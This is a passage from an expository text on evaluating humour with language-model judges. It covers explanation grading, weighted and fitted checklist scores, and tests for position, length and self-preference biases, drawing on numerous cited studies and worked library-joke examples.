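A related method is to have a model explain a joke and then grade the explanation. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022) introduced an early test of this kind using cartoons from *The New Yorker*. Models had to match captions to cartoons, identify winning captions and explain why a caption was funny. Explanations are easier to grade than jokes because there is usually a fact to get right, such as what the punchline implies.

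*Comparing Apples to Oranges* scored explanations of jokes separately for accuracy and completeness, each from 0 to 5. The researchers wrote reference explanations for 600 jokes and graded 4,800 explanations by eight models. An explanation that names the word behind a pun but not its two meanings can score 5 for accuracy and about 2 for completeness. The models generally scored lower on completeness, so they left out details more often than they made mistakes.

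One of the researchers graded every explanation, and two students regraded 320 of them. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.574 for accuracy and 0.553 for completeness, about the same as the 0.57 that Castro and colleagues reported for Spanish tweets. Graders may have facts to check in an explanation, but they still have to decide whether a missing detail is "minor" (4 points) or "important" (3 points).

Narad, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Which LLMs Get the Joke?*, avoid some of this difficulty by breaking each joke into one to three short points. One cartoon shows a politician speaking to woodland animals, with the caption "As a weasel, I need your vote." A correct explanation must mention that people insult politicians by calling them weasels, and that "weasel" here means both the animal and the insult. Each point covers one idea and leaves out opinions about how funny the joke is. A language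 model then checks whether the explanation contains each point.

The researchers had this grader assess each sample explanation ten times to find vague points. They rewrote or removed points on which its verdicts disagreed more than 30% of the time, and repeated this until fewer than 5% of the points had this problem. This reduced the number of points from 655 to 499. A former cartoon editor of *The New Yorker* reviewed 30 of the remaining points and found them all fair.

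The grader, GPT-4o, agreed with human experts on 92% of 300 decisions. It was lenient, crediting 14.8% of the points that the experts considered missing and rejecting only 6.5% of those they found. Narad and colleagues therefore treat the models' scores as upper limits. The best model in their tests, OpenAI's o3, covered 87.5% of the points.

This kind of grading tests whether a model understands a joke, not whether the joke is funny. A model can explain the library pun perfectly by giving both meanings of "fine", even though the pun is overused. The New Yorker captions in Narad and colleagues' test all finished in the top three of their contests, so the models never had to tell a good caption from a bad one. The researchers deliberately left out taste because they thought earlier tests had mixed understanding with knowledge of what a particular audience likes.

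Explanations are still a useful check on a judge. If a judge can't explain why the man in Bolivia starts packing, it has no sound basis for rating the joke. Before testing the judge's ratings, the developer can have it explain a sample of library jokes, after writing down two or three points that each explanation should cover. A judge that misses these points is unlikely to rate such jokes well. Even if it covers them, the developer still needs to check that its ratings match those of library users.

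## Combining the answers and testing whether the breakdown helps

A checklist gives a yes or no to each question, but a developer choosing one joke out of twelve needs a single score for each joke or a ranking. The rule for combining the answers can change which joke wins. The developer also needs to know whether the combined score predicts readers' choices any better than asking the judge which joke is funnier.

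### Four ways to combine the answers

The Bolivia joke got a yes on all seven questions about the library headline, but the questions fitted that joke from the start. A fairer test needs new jokes. Here are two more invented responses, again fifteen words long:

- **The polished pun:** "The library has scrapped its late fees, and Gary in Leeds says that is fine."
- **The fee joke:** "After 40 years of late fees, the library can finally afford to stop charging them."

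A writer might follow the checklist and produce the polished pun, which ends on "fine" and names a person and a place but is still the stale pun. The fee joke implies that the library has grown rich on fines. It stays within one situation, so the answer to question 2 is no, and questions 3 and 4 don't apply. Suppose most library users prefer the fee joke to both puns.

| Question | Pun | Polished pun | Fee joke | Bolivia joke |
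|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Adds an idea to the news | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Combines two meanings or situations | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3. Connection is clear without explanation | Yes | Yes | Does not apply | Yes |
| 4. Revealing words come last | No | Yes | Does not apply | Yes |
| 5. Reader infers an unstated event | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Includes a new person or place | No | Yes | No | Yes |
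| 7. Idea is missing from ten quick attempts | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Share of yes answers** | 3/7 | 5/7 | 3/7 | 7/7 |

**The share of yes answers** gives every question equal weight. The stale pun and the fee joke tie at 0.43, and the polished pun beats both with 0.71. Leaving out the questions that don't apply raises the fee joke to 3/5 (0.60), which breaks the tie but still leaves it behind the polished pun.

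**A weighted share** lets the developer make some questions count for more. Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, a test of how AI systems handle unsolved biomedical questions, uses the formula

score = Σ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ,

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of criterion *i*, from 1 to 3, and *v*ᵢ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the developer of the library checklist gives question 7 a weight of 3, question 5 a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 1. The weights add up to 10. The polished pun scores 5/10, and the fee joke scores 6/10 even if the questions that don't apply count as noes. The order is now right, but only because the developer knew the right order when choosing the weights.

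**Dominance** compares jokes without weighting the criteria. Joke A beats joke B if it does at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to compare essays, to avoid assuming how much of one quality makes up for a lack of another. Under this rule, the Bolivia joke beats the other three responses, and the polished pun beats the original one. The polished pun and the fee joke each do better on some criteria, so the rule does not rank one above the other.

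Dominance decides fewer pairs of jokes as the number of questions grows. If coin tosses decided all the answers, one joke would dominate the other in about 25% of pairs with seven questions and 1.5% with seventeen. In practice, a joke that does well on one question tends to do well on the others, so the rule would decide more pairs than that, but it is unlikely to fully rank twelve jokes.

**Fitted weights** come from human choices. The developer shows readers many pairs of jokes, has the judge answer the checklist for each joke, and lets a program find the weights that best predict which joke the readers chose. A common model is logistic regression:

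P(readers choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*)), with *d* = Σ *w*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ).

Here *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are 1 for a yes and 0 otherwise. This is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale, with each joke's rating replaced by a weighted sum of its answers.

Suppose the program arrives at weights of 0.2 for each of questions 1 to 4, 0.6 for question 5, 0 for question 6 and 1.0 for question 7. Nobody had to decide in advance that freshness should count for more than naming Gary. With these weights, the polished pun's answers add up to 0.8 and the fee joke's to 1.8. The difference is 1.0, so the model predicts that about 73% of readers would choose the fee joke.

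If two jokes get identical answers, no choice of weights can separate them. Reweighting the dimensions would not have helped in Ajayi and Mitra's four-dimension test when the judge gave joke after joke the same four scores. Fitting the weights also can't add a quality that none of the questions covers, and it can only partly make up for a judge that answers a question badly. Even if "Gary in Leeds" makes the pun worse, the polished pun scores at least as high as the original unless question 4 or question 6 gets a negative weight. That would penalise every joke with a well-placed ending or a new person in it.

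### Seventeen features learned from human choices

Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026) tested fitted weights on jokes in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, which describes one of the top-ranked MWAHAHA systems. The system writes 50 candidate jokes for each task, removes those that break the rules or repeat each other, and picks one with a model of readers' preferences.

To choose the features, Tikhonov and Ivanov took pairs of jokes that people had compared and had a language model write 7 to 10 short descriptions of how the jokes in each pair differed. This produced several thousand descriptions. A program grouped similar ones and discarded the small groups, and a language model merged the duplicates. The 17 remaining features include a clear punchline, economy of words, avoiding cliché, self-deprecation and dark humour.

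A language model then either scored each joke separately on these features, or read both jokes and rated which one better matched each feature, on a scale from 0 (joke B) to 1 (joke A). In one pair of jokes about pi, the first has a speaker who knows all the digits but forgets the order, and the second has a friend with an irrational fear of pi. The model gave the second joke full marks for wordplay, gave the first full marks for natural dialogue, and rated their punchlines equally clear.

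Two rounds of regression turned these ratings into a prediction. The first reduced the weights of unhelpful features to zero, and the second fitted the remaining weights, keeping them small so that a few unusual pairs would not distort them. The baseline was a judge that saw both jokes and answered only which was better.

Tikhonov and Ivanov tested all three methods on jokes with Reddit votes, jokes compared by paid assessors, and machine-written one-liners compared by visitors to their website, Humor Arena. They fitted the models on nine tenths of each collection, tested them on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until each tenth had been used for testing. The table shows the percentage of human choices that each method predicted correctly.

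| Collection | Features compared in pairs | Features scored separately | Bare judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83% | 63% | 41% |
| Paid assessors | 64% | 58% | 32% |
| Humor Arena | 77% | 45% | 37% |

The models using the 17 features outperformed the overall verdict by 32 to 42 percentage points, but some or all of that gap could come from the human labels. The feature models were trained on thousands of human choices, while the judge giving the overall verdict had no such examples and no description of the audience.

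Other work on humour suggests that labels matter a great deal. The *New Yorker* caption model in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* reached 82.4% accuracy, up from an earlier best of 67%, partly through better descriptions of the cartoons and explanations of the jokes. Training the model on the crowd's preferences was very effective, but telling it to imitate particular groups of readers made little difference.

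#### Why the bare judge scored below 50%

The bare judge's scores are also suspiciously low. Guessing at random between two answers would get about half the pairs right, as would always picking the first joke if the order was random. Neither explains an accuracy of 32%.

The judge's preferences may be the opposite of the readers', in which case a developer could make its verdicts useful by reversing them. Reversing them all would give accuracies of 59%, 68% and 63%, and 68% is higher than the 64% that the features achieved with the paid assessors. A regression with the judge's verdict as its only input would learn this reversal from the human labels.

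A likelier explanation is that the judge often answered "equal" or gave no usable answer, and the scoring counted both as errors. For Humor Arena, Tikhonov and Ivanov removed the pairs that visitors had marked as both good or both bad, so a tie could never match the human label. They do not report how they counted the judge's ties. If the judge was right on 60% of the pairs it decided and tied on 32% to 47% of all pairs, it would get the three scores in the table. That tie rate is plausible, since HumorRank's early comparison prompt also often led to ties.

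The model that scored jokes separately reached only 45% on Humor Arena even after training on Humor Arena's own labels, while the version trained on Reddit reached 54% there. Ties or unstable fitting may explain this odd result. Whatever the cause, having human labels doesn't guarantee a good model.

The fairest comparison in the study is between the two feature models, which used the same 17 features and the same human choices. The model that compared jokes directly on each feature did better by 20, 6 and 32 points. This supports asking sub-questions about pairs of jokes, but it doesn't show that sub-questions work better than an overall verdict. Testing that would require making the bare judge choose a winner every time and putting its verdicts through the same fitting.

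The contest itself doesn't settle the matter either, since the organisers' simple baseline also tied for first place.

#### Moving the weights to another audience

Tikhonov and Ivanov also tested each pairwise model on the other two collections:

| Fitted to | Tested on Reddit | Tested on paid assessors | Tested on Humor Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Paid assessors | 72% | 64% | 66% |
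| Humor Arena | 61% | 61% | 77% |

Weights fitted to Reddit votes were almost useless on the other two collections, at 52% and 51%. A developer who saw only the 83% result would have expected the weights to predict well what people find funny. The fitting kept the clear punchline and the overturned expectation as features in all three collections, but other features mattered to only one community.

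Differences between audiences may not explain the whole drop. The collections also contain different jokes, and Reddit's votes are a noisy measure of funniness. The model fitted to the assessors did better on Reddit than on the assessors' own choices, so some collections must be easier to predict than others. To isolate the effect of the audience, researchers would need several groups to compare the same jokes. Until then, a developer whose readers are library users should fit the weights to library users' choices, or at least test weights fitted to another audience on those choices.

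### Separating the questions from the fitting

*LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025), a study of chatbots, includes the control that the joke study lacks. It was designed to predict how satisfied people were after a conversation with an IT help system. The judge, GPT-3.5, answered nine questions about each conversation, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. One question was about overall satisfaction, and the other eight were about qualities such as naturalness, conciseness and the use of sources.

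The researchers asked each question separately and kept the probability of every possible answer. A small neural network turned these probabilities into a predicted rating. For each human rater, the network added a set of individual weights to the weights shared by all raters, so it could learn that one person gives mostly 4s, or that another cares more about conciseness.

The training data consisted of 741 ratings that 24 professional annotators gave to conversations with simulated users. For the test, 13 of the same annotators held 223 real conversations with the systems and rated their own satisfaction. Hashemi and colleagues measured how well the predictions correlated with these ratings.

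| Information used to predict satisfaction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Judge's answer to the overall question, not fitted | 0.14 |
| Judge's answer to the overall question, fitted to each rater | 0.21 |
| Judge's answers to all nine questions, fitted without individual weights | 0.20 |
| Judge's answers to the eight narrower questions, fitted to each rater | 0.29 |
| Judge's answers to all nine questions, fitted to each rater | 0.35 |
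| The same, plus the rater's own answers to the eight narrower questions | 0.72 |

The breakdown helped in this task. Fitting the overall question to human ratings raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.21, and adding the eight narrower questions raised it to 0.35. Both steps used the same ratings, so human labels alone can't explain the second improvement.

The breakdown helped only when the network knew whose rating it was predicting. Without weights for each rater, the nine questions did no better than the fitted overall question. This makes the method less useful for a public chatbot, because a new user has no earlier ratings to learn from. For jokes, a developer might ask each new library user to rate ten examples, then use those ratings to estimate whether that user minds stale puns.

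The last row of the table shows that most of the error came from the judge answering the narrower questions differently from the rater. When Hashemi and colleagues gave the network the rater's own answers, the correlation doubled to 0.72. The judge's answers on redundancy, conciseness and efficiency had almost no correlation with people's. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and a current one would probably answer better. The same check would be useful for jokes. If people's own checklist answers predict which joke they prefer but the judge's answers do not, the developer should improve the judge or the wording of the questions before adjusting the weights.

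The researchers also removed one question at a time. Removing the question about whether the system cited sources lowered the correlation to 0.08, while removing the question about redundancy hardly changed it. A developer can use this test to shorten a checklist.

### One overall judgment against separate criteria

Huynh and colleagues found no consistent advantage to using separate criteria. They used GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to judge school essays and chatbots' responses to instructions. Three experts had scored each of 250 chatbot responses from 1 to 5 overall and answered yes-or-no questions about whether it met each part of the instruction. The researchers used Kendall's tau to compare the models' overall scores with the experts' scores, and the models' yes-or-no answers with the experts' answers.

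| What the judge was asked | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| Each question in a separate prompt | 0.464 | 0.445 |
| All the questions in one prompt | 0.167 | 0.166 |

Asking all the questions in one prompt was by far the worst option. The judges said yes far too often. When each question had its own prompt, their answers were distributed more like the experts'. The CheckEval pilot found no such difference, so the effect evidently depends on the judge and the questions.

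Huynh and colleagues suggest that using the share of yes answers as the score is part of the problem, because it gives every question equal weight. That can't explain the fall from 0.464 to 0.167, since only the way of asking changed. But the experts' own answers support the concern, because their overall scores and their shares of yes answers had a tau of only about 0.5. Even a judge that matched every expert answer would therefore often rank two responses differently from the experts' overall scores.

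The essay results varied with the rubric. In one set of essays, the instructions for the overall score were long and complicated, and GPT-4o's scores agreed with people's better on four of the five separate criteria than on the overall score. In the other two sets, which had simpler overall instructions, agreement was lower on every criterion than on the overall score. Adding background and three scored example essays to the prompts improved GPT-4o's agreement with people on all the criteria.

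These figures compare a judge's scores on each criterion with human scores on the same criterion, so they measure how well the judge applies the criteria but not whether the criteria together predict overall quality. With the library checklist, for example, the judge and the readers could agree about whether a joke's revealing words come last, and the readers might still prefer a joke whose revealing words come earlier.

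It may also be better to use a checklist for only some texts. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* found that using checklists selectively tended to improve pairwise comparisons but helped direct scoring less consistently. Many of the checklist questions whose answers had little correlation with human scores still matched criteria that people had written. A low correlation can therefore result from inconsistent human scores as well as from a poor question.

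### Agreement that hides what matters

A breakdown can make judges agree with each other much more. For each question in *OpenBioRQ*, a language model writes five to eight criteria, which Jeong freezes before grading starts. One question is whether treatments that target the brain's waste-clearance system could slow Alzheimer's disease. A good answer must acknowledge that no such treatment has entered a clinical trial for Alzheimer's, and must not claim that one has been proven to work.

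The rank correlation between judges was 0.35 when they scored answers on a few general dimensions and 0.82 when they used the frozen checklists. The checklists made scoring much more reliable because they specify what a good answer contains. With general dimensions, each judge has to decide that, and judges decide differently.

The higher correlation between judges would appear even if the list contained the wrong criteria. Suppose a checklist for jokes asked only whether the response contains the word "library", has more than twelve words and ends with a full stop. Every judge would give the same answers, so the correlation would be perfect, but the scores would not measure funniness. Similarly, two judges who use the library checklist with equal weights will both rank the polished pun above the fee joke and be wrong about which one readers prefer.

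Testing validity requires comparing the checklist scores with the judgments of people who know the subject, which Jeong leaves to future work. A smaller check on a different question, whether cited papers supported the claims attached to them, shows why this matters. Two judges' verdicts had a kappa of 0.755, but when a person who was not a medical expert checked 50 citations, kappa with the two judges was only 0.29 and 0.51. The sample deliberately included many disputed citations, and the person may have been wrong about some, but agreement between the two judges was still a poor guide to their agreement with a person.

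Human readers can produce the same pattern. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, had three students of Korean language and literature score 30 Korean essays on 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. School students had written six of the essays, and four language models had written the other 24. The intraclass correlation for the average of the three readers, the measure used for the joke writers in JEST, came out very differently for different parts of the score:

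| Part of the score | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
| Total out of 100 | 0.821 |
| Creativity of the content | 0.405 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | 0.231 |

The total looks dependable, and the models averaged 71.79 points against the students' 53.44. But spelling and a suitably formal style account for 8.19 points of the 18.35-point gap, and all 72 ratings of the models' spelling were at the maximum. The students scored higher on creativity of content, averaging 4.44 points against 2.78 for the best of the four models. They also had the highest average for natural phrasing.

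A total can be reliable even when readers disagree about some of its parts. If the essays differ widely on criteria that are easy to score, those differences outweigh, in the total, the disagreements about creativity. Someone who saw only the figure of 0.821 might conclude that the readers agreed on which essays were the most creative.

The study has only six student essays, too few to show whether students or models write better. The readers had also helped design the rubric after seeing which earlier essays came from models. They guessed the source of each essay while scoring it, which may have affected their scores. But the study does show why a developer should report agreement for every question as well as for the total. If a library checklist had five questions about format and two about freshness, the judge and the readers could agree closely on the total while disagreeing about which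 jokes were stale.

### Whether a sum can measure qualities that interact

Some critics think no weighted list can capture creative quality. Zou and Xu (2026), in *Creative Quality Alignment*, argue that the qualities of a story are closely linked. A character's psychology shapes what can plausibly happen next, the events limit the tone, and the tone affects the theme. Scoring each quality separately and adding up the scores leaves out these connections, whatever the weights.

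Zou and Xu base this partly on their own experience. They once designed a scoring scheme with six main dimensions, each split into two or three parts, some of which they split again. Annotators could tell that a paragraph did not work as a whole, but could not assign the failure to any one part. Zou and Xu dropped the scheme and instead recorded experts explaining their judgments in conversation. They give no figures for the scheme's failure. In later experiments they trained a small model on these explanations, but did not compare it with a weighted checklist.

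A weighted sum of the answers to two questions can be correct even when the answers are strongly related. For example, short jokes might nearly always end with their punchline, while being short and ending with the punchline each add a fixed amount to how funny readers find a joke. Zou and Xu are therefore mistaken in saying that a weighted sum assumes the dimensions are conditionally independent.

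A weighted sum assumes that changing one answer has the same effect on the score whatever the other answers are. Statisticians call this additivity. For example, if adding a specific place raises one joke's score by half a point, it must do the same for every joke.

"Bolivia" breaks this assumption, because it helps the fugitive joke but not the pun. Suppose that readers give these average ratings from 0 to 3:

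| | Without "Bolivia" | With "Bolivia" | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugitive joke | 2.0 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| Pun on "fine" | 1.2 | 0.8 | −0.4 |

No single weight for "includes a specific place" can produce both effects. A weight fitted to these four ratings would be +0.05, halfway between the two effects. A developer might conclude that specific places hardly matter, although they matter in both responses.

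One reply to the objection is to add an interaction term, which is a weight that applies only when two answers are both yes. Let *s* be 1 if the response includes the specific place, and let *f* be 1 if it is the fugitive joke. The formula

score = 1.2 − 0.4*s* + 0.8*f* + 0.9*sf*

gives all four ratings exactly. The difficulty is the number of terms. Seven questions form 21 pairs and 17 features form 136, before counting combinations of three or more. A developer with a few hundred human ratings can't estimate that many weights reliably, so it makes sense to add only the interactions for which there is a reason.

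The developer can also include the interaction in the question by asking whether the specific detail helps the reader get the joke. The answer for Bolivia would be yes in the fugitive joke and no in the pun, so a single positive weight would work, but the judge would have to decide whether the detail helps, which is the harder part of the task.

Another option is a model that can learn interactions without being given a list of them. The network used by Hashemi and colleagues is not a weighted sum, so it can treat conciseness as more important when an answer is also repetitive. Its success shows that a quality can be broken into questions without adding up the answers. How much interactions matter is still unclear, because the improvement may have come mainly from the extra questions and the individual weights.

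Zou and Xu also make an argument that is harder to answer, which is that any list of questions is fixed in advance, while a good piece of writing may succeed in a way that whoever wrote the list did not foresee. The fee joke, for example, works through irony, and the library checklist has no question about irony. Neither interaction terms nor a neural network can recover a quality that none of the answers records.

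The most practical response is to keep an overall verdict alongside the answers to the narrower questions. Hashemi and colleagues included an overall question among their nine, and leaving it out lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.29, so it evidently added information that the other eight didn't capture. For jokes, the developer can ask for the overall verdict in a separate prompt, so that the checklist doesn't influence it, and fit its weight together with the weights of the other answers.

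The two results are also useful when they conflict. If the judge rates the fee joke 4 out of 5 but its checklist score is 0.43, someone should read the joke. The judge may have overrated it. But if readers also like it, and the same thing happens with other ironic jokes, the developer knows to add a question about irony to the next version of the checklist.

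## Finding and reducing the judge's biases

A judge may prefer one library joke to another because it appeared first in the prompt, was longer or came from the judge's own model. Collecting more verdicts from the same judge doesn't remove these biases, so the developer has to test for each one separately.

### Order of presentation

A judge's preference between two jokes shouldn't depend on their order in the prompt, but it often does. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had eight judges compare chatbot replies that contained advertising, then repeated every comparison with the replies swapped. On average, 31.4% of the verdicts were inconsistent, and the rate was 24.4% even for the most consistent judge.

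The favoured position varies between judges. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), judges leaned towards the first answer in all five languages covered. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which compares judges on summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever text came second in both orders 794 times and whichever came first only once. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was much more balanced, at 68 and 38.

The layout of the prompt can also bias the judge. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from *The Guardian*. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked whichever summary came first on 52% of pairs and whichever came second on 1%. When the article came after them, the figures were 7% and 26%. Judges favoured the summary next to the article in seven of the eight combinations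 of judge and layout. Moving the headline from the top of a joke prompt to the bottom could therefore reverse the judge's position bias.

The cause of position bias is uncertain. Earlier research found that language models make best use of information at the beginning and end of a prompt. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges choose by position when they can't tell which text is better. Their evidence is indirect. Pairs with inconsistent verdicts were barely more alike in wording and content than other pairs, but this doesn't rule out the explanation, because two texts can differ in wording and still be equally good.

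If the explanation is right, jokes should be especially vulnerable to position bias because judges find them hard to rank. *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models on *Cards Against Humanity*, a party game in which players complete a sentence with the funniest of several cards. Each model chose from ten cards, and all five favoured cards in certain positions. DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the third card too often, and Grok 4 picked the last too often. When the researchers reshuffled the cards, the models chose the same card again in only 50% to 63% of rounds, although some of the changes were due to random sampling of the models' answers.

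#### An order-swap test

Suppose that a developer has a judge compare 100 pairs of library jokes in both orders, with these results:

| The judge picked | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The same joke in both orders | 70 |
| Whichever joke came first | 24 |
| Whichever joke came second | 6 |

The judge's verdict changed in 30 of the 100 pairs when the order was swapped. In 24 of these it chose whichever output came first both times, and in 6 whichever came second. Random mistakes would split about evenly between the two positions and would produce a split at least this uneven only about once in 700 tests, so the judge almost certainly favours the first position. Random mistakes probably account for about 12 of the 30 changes (6 in each direction) and position bias for the other 18.

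The judge picked the first joke in 118 of 200 verdicts, or 59%, which makes the problem look smaller. That count includes one verdict from each of the 70 consistent pairs and two from each of the 24 pairs where the judge picked the first joke both times.

Repeating the comparisons in the same order would not reveal position bias. In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a judge compared human-edited videos with AI-edited ones. Repeated runs in the same order agreed on 83% to 87% of pairs, but the human edits won 55.6% of comparisons when they came first and 20.2% when they came second.

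The standard remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and accept a winner only if the verdicts agree, which leaves 30 of the 100 pairs without a winner. Varying the order from one comparison to the next, as HumorRank does, needs half as many judgements, but position then decides some comparisons at random, which makes the difference between the models look smaller. If one model would win 70% of comparisons on quality alone and position decides 18% of them, its recorded win rate will be 0.82 × 70% + 0.18 × 50%, or about 66%.

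Allowing ties doesn't reliably make judges more consistent when the order of the options is swapped. When Zarei and colleagues added a tie option to a plain comparison, inconsistency rose in six of eight settings, partly because judges chose a tie in one order and a winner in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 chose a tie only once in 1,200 pairs with the article first, yet its inconsistency rose from 53% to 70%.

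A combination of changes worked better. The judges compared the summaries on four separate criteria, wrote an analysis before each verdict and could declare a tie. This reduced inconsistency by 44% to 65% compared with judging the same criteria without the analysis or the tie option. But the judges declared a tie in both orders in 51% to 67% of cases, and picked the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29%. Such verdicts reflect close calls better, but they may not help a developer who has to choose one of twelve jokes.

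Long lists can also have a strong order bias. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026) had judges rank lists of five texts, in random order, by how humorous they were. Llama 70B put the first text in last place in 39% of 75 lists, and Qwen 72B did so in 67%. Chance would give 20%. A developer who uses lists should shuffle each one several times and average the ranks.

### Length

In Zarei and colleagues' study, judges comparing the models' first drafts chose the longer summary in about 74% of the comparisons with a consistent winner, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. The judges may have been biased towards length, but a longer summary can also contain more useful facts, and the study had no human ratings to show which summaries readers preferred.

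*PRIMEAPE* measures a judge's length bias by comparing its choices with people's. For example, if readers choose the longer of two jokes 45% of the time and a judge chooses it 60% of the time, the judge's bias is 15 points. On the paper's similar measure, GPT-4o-mini favoured long answers 11.3 points more than people did, and Llama 3.3 70B 9.9 points more. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favoured them about 2 points less.

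A developer can also test directly for length bias by padding jokes. The Bolivia joke might become "Somewhere in Bolivia, a man with a false name and a library book that he borrowed many years ago suddenly starts packing." The seven extra words spell out what a reader would infer, so most readers should prefer the original. If the judge prefers the padded version of many jokes, whichever version comes first, it is rewarding length or explanation. The three original library responses are equally long, so length can't affect how a judge ranks them.

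The simplest remedy is to compare texts of equal length. Asking a model for a specific length isn't enough, because in the summary study only 7% to 60% of first drafts, depending on the model, came within 10% of the target. The researchers therefore had a program count the words and send each draft back with only the count, the target and the difference, until the length was right. Winning summaries were then about one word longer than losing ones on average, and the longer summary won 57% of the time. A one-word difference seems too small to explain the remaining advantage by itself, so differences in content may be partly responsible.

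Under a 20-word limit, a judge may still compare an 8-word joke with a 20-word one, but forcing every joke to fifteen words could ruin the timing of some. A developer can instead add the difference in length to the regression that predicts choices between jokes, and fit the regression once to the judge's choices and once to readers' choices. If length has a much larger weight for the judge, the developer can replace the judge's weight with the readers'. This keeps any preference readers have for short jokes, but it needs enough human choices to estimate that preference.

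### Self-preference and family preference

Self-preference is how much more a judge favours its own model's outputs than other raters do. A judge may often pick its own jokes because they are better, so how often it does so doesn't measure self-preference. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) makes this objection to earlier studies that asked a model whether its own text was better than another model's.

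#### HumorRank's screening on five headlines

Ajayi and Mitra rejected GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges because of a small trial in which each compared pairs of jokes by nine models, including itself, about the same five headlines. Each judge compared its own joke with eight others per headline, or 40 times in total. Both judges picked their own joke in 35 of those 40 comparisons (87.5%).

The table shows these rates alongside the same models' win rates in the full tournament on 300 headlines. It also includes two other models that Ajayi and Mitra tried as judges on ten headlines.

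| Model | Win rate when judging itself | Llama judge | Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 84.0% | 80.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5% | 62.6% | 55.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | about 75% | 49.8% | 52.9% |
| Qwen 3 32B | about 57.5% | 45.0% | 49.3% |

GPT-5 and Gemini each picked their own jokes 87.5% of the time when judging. That is only 3.5 points above GPT-5's win rate under the Llama judge, so it is little evidence of self-preference. It is 24.9 points above Gemini's win rate under the same judge, which is much more suspicious.

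The sample is small. If the 40 comparisons were independent, the 95% interval around 87.5% would run from about 74% to 95%, which includes GPT-5's 84.0% but not Gemini's 62.6%. But the comparisons involve only five of Gemini's jokes, and one excellent joke could win all eight of its comparisons, so the real uncertainty is larger. Those five jokes may also have been better than Gemini's average. A fairer test would use the Llama judge's verdicts on the same five headlines.

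The Llama judge could also be biased, either by underrating Gemini's jokes or by having similar preferences to GPT-5. The Qwen judge produces similar gaps, 6.8 points for GPT-5 and 31.7 for Gemini, but it could make the same errors as the Llama judge. Human ratings would show whether the judges are biased, and five headlines need only 180 comparisons.

The same method can test the two judges that Ajayi and Mitra kept. They point out that the Llama judge ranked its own jokes eighth of nine, but it could still have overrated them. Comparing the two judges' results is more informative. On the headlines, Llama's jokes won 21.8% of comparisons under the Llama judge and 19.8% under the Qwen judge, a gap of only 2 points. The Qwen judge's own model did not compete, but two other models from the same developer did. Their win rates were 2.4 and 4.3 points higher under the Qwen judge than under the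 Llama judge, which could reflect a slight preference for models from its own family.

#### Three judges of translated puns

A larger study shows how misleading the raw rate can be. In *Searching for Sound-Meaning Collisions*, Taylor, Brikman and Awate (2026) had four models translate 4,061 English puns into French. Three of the models then judged the translations, in shuffled order and with the models' names hidden. Each judge ranked them as a comedian, a linguist, an editor and a translator, and the system combined the four rankings. The table shows how often each model's translation came first.

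| Judge | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 34.9% | 40.1% | 11.9% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.1% | 65.0% | 6.6% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.5% | 29.0% | 27.1% | 13.4% |

Gemini picked its own translations 65.0% of the time, about 30 points more often than the other two judges picked them on average. Taylor and colleagues describe Claude's and GPT-5.5's preferences for their own translations as weaker. Claude picked its own 27.1% of the time, but the other judges picked Claude's only 9% of the time on average, so its gap is about 18 points. GPT-5.5 picked its own more often than Claude did, but its gap is about 11 points. There were no human ratings, so these gaps measure disagreement between models and don't show which judge was right.

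#### Separating self-preference from leniency

A judge that gives absolute scores may overrate its own jokes because it overrates every joke. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, the study of Japanese Oogiri jokes, includes enough scores to check this. GPT-4.1 gave its own jokes an average of 2.90 out of 4 for funniness, while people gave them 1.62. The table shows how much higher each judge's average was than people's.

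| Judge | On its own jokes | On the other two models' jokes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.27 | 1.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.54 | 1.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.33 | 1.16 |

The high scores for machine-written jokes in *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* mostly reflect leniency towards jokes by models in general, although the paper presents them as self-preference. GPT-4.1 and Gemini overrated rival models' jokes about as much as their own, and Claude favoured its own by only 0.17 points.

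A better estimate of self-preference is the judge's gap on its own jokes minus its gap on rivals' jokes. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) uses a similar correction. It predicts each score from how high the judge tends to score and how good the writer is, then checks whether the judge scores its own family's texts higher than predicted. It found self-preference overall, although Claude Sonnet underrated its own family's texts.

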